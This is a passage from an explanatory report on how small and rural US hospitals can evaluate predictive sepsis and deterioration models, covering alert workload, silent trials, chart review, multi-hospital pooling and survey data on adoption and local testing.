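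The workload figures also need checking. At a PPV of 20%, the study reports an average of 7 alerts a day at Akron City Hospital in one part of the paper and 29 in another, the latter at a slightly higher sensitivity. The larger number is more plausible. The department had about 166 encounters a day, and at the system's average sepsis rate of 3.4%, five or six of them would involve sepsis. Catching three-quarters of these when one alert in five is correct takes about 21 alerts. A hospital that planned its staffing around 7 alerts a day would be badly understaffed.

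### A silent run and review by hand

Valan and colleagues recommend setting the final threshold after a silent trial. In this trial, the model runs on live data and frontline clinicians judge whether the patients it flags deserve a review, but nobody uses the scores to treat patients. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial shows which inputs reach the model in time. For example, a laboratory result that arrives at noon can't affect a score calculated at 10 a.m.

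A hospital with 5,000 encounters a year and a sepsis prevalence of 0.9% would have about 1,250 encounters and 11 sepsis cases in three months. At the original alert threshold, the model would flag about 155 patients, or fewer than two a day, and 7 of them would have sepsis. At ten minutes per record, a nurse or doctor could review all 155 in 26 hours. At the higher threshold, the model would flag about 41 patients, and 4 of them would have sepsis.

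Four or five patients with sepsis would be among the 1,095 without an alert, so a random sample of 100 of those records would probably contain none. Reviewers can find these patients more efficiently by reading the records of all unflagged patients who died, moved to another hospital or received intravenous antibiotics. Riley and colleagues' checklist includes whether the assessors determined the outcome without knowing the predictors, so the reviewers should not see the model's score while they decide who had sepsis.

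For each correct alert, the reviewers should also note whether staff had already called a doctor or ordered treatment. If five of the seven alerts came after the antibiotics, the model would have given staff new information about two patients in three months. The reviewers can then calculate NEWS for those two patients to see whether it would have flagged them without the model.

Alerts per day matter as much as accuracy on a ward with one nurse at night. *Using workload capacity indicators* (2026) reports the workload created by four simple scores at 11 Australian hospitals. Depending on the alert level, NEWS2 produced 1.9 to 5.5 alerts per 100 patient-days, and Between the Flags, a chart-based system, produced 4.1 to 18. At a hospital with ten inpatients, even the highest of these rates would mean about two alerts a day. An imported model that produces several times as many alerts would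 need a much higher PPV to justify the extra work.

Three months at one hospital can reveal missing inputs, an unmanageable workload or alerts that come too late, but 11 cases can't establish accuracy. Similar hospitals can collect enough cases by evaluating the model together. Ten hospitals of this size would collect 100 cases in under three months and 400 in under eleven, provided that they ran the same version of the model and defined sepsis in the same way. Each would still have to count its own alerts and correct its own intercept, and the group should report results by hospital as well as pooled, since a good average can hide poor performance at one hospital. Little published work could replace this evaluation. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* reviews 14 studies of predictive AI in the rural United States, only one of which tested a model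 in a different location.

### Accurate alerts that change nothing

A silent run can't show whether alerts improve care. Net benefit can't either, because it counts every true positive as a benefit, which assumes that staff always respond and that the response always helps. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which emergency doctors received a machine-learning risk score, RISKINDEX. Its AUROC was 0.84, at least as good as the doctors' intuition and better than the standard scores in the trial. Doctors changed the treatment plan for only 1 of 644 patients, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar with and without the score.

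An alert tied to a definite response may do more than a risk score shown to a doctor. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, Xi (2026) summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of alerts that automatically called the rapid response team. The system was associated with fewer inpatient deaths and more calls to the team. Other changes in care could explain the association, but it fits the RISKINDEX result, since a doctor can ignore a number more easily than a team can ignore a call. A hospital with no rapid response team would have to decide beforehand who answers an alert and what that person can do at night.

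### Use and testing at small US hospitals

Small hospitals use predictive models less than large ones do, according to a 2024 national survey described in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025).

| Hospitals using predictive AI in the patient record system, 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| Critical access hospitals | 50% |
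| All other hospitals | 80% |
| Rural | 56% |
| Urban | 81% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% |

Most of the gap in predictive AI use between critical access hospitals and others is associated with characteristics that accompany critical access status, rather than with the status itself. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed the 2025 survey, in which 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks. After adjustment for size, ownership, record vendor and other characteristics, critical access hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI. The difference was 24 points for health system membership and 21 points for use of Epic's record system.

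In 2024, 82% of hospitals that used these models reported evaluating at least some of them for accuracy and 71% reported evaluating all or most, while 15% did not know. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural, independent and critical access hospitals were less likely to report local evaluation. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey asked about evaluation with data from the hospital "or health system", so a 15-bed hospital could truthfully report a local evaluation that included none of its own patients.

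The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes research by Paige Nong and colleagues. Possible reasons why hospitals skip these tests include cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires them. Testing was more common at hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to large systems or built their own models.

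Clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't replace a local test, because a cleared model may not improve on what a hospital already has. The FDA treats software that uses record data to warn of deterioration as a medical device, but by October 2024 it had cleared only two general warning scores, the Rothman Index and eCART, according to Edelson and colleagues. The Rothman Index did no better than NEWS at the Yale hospitals. The Epic index, the most widely available, had not gone through FDA clearance.

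Much of the guidance for hospitals is advisory. Chang and colleagues point to a voluntary risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology and to federal self-assessment guides on the safety of record systems. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends setting up a multidisciplinary oversight group early. At a critical access hospital, that group may be the same two or three people who answer the alerts, which is another reason to share the work with neighbouring hospitals.
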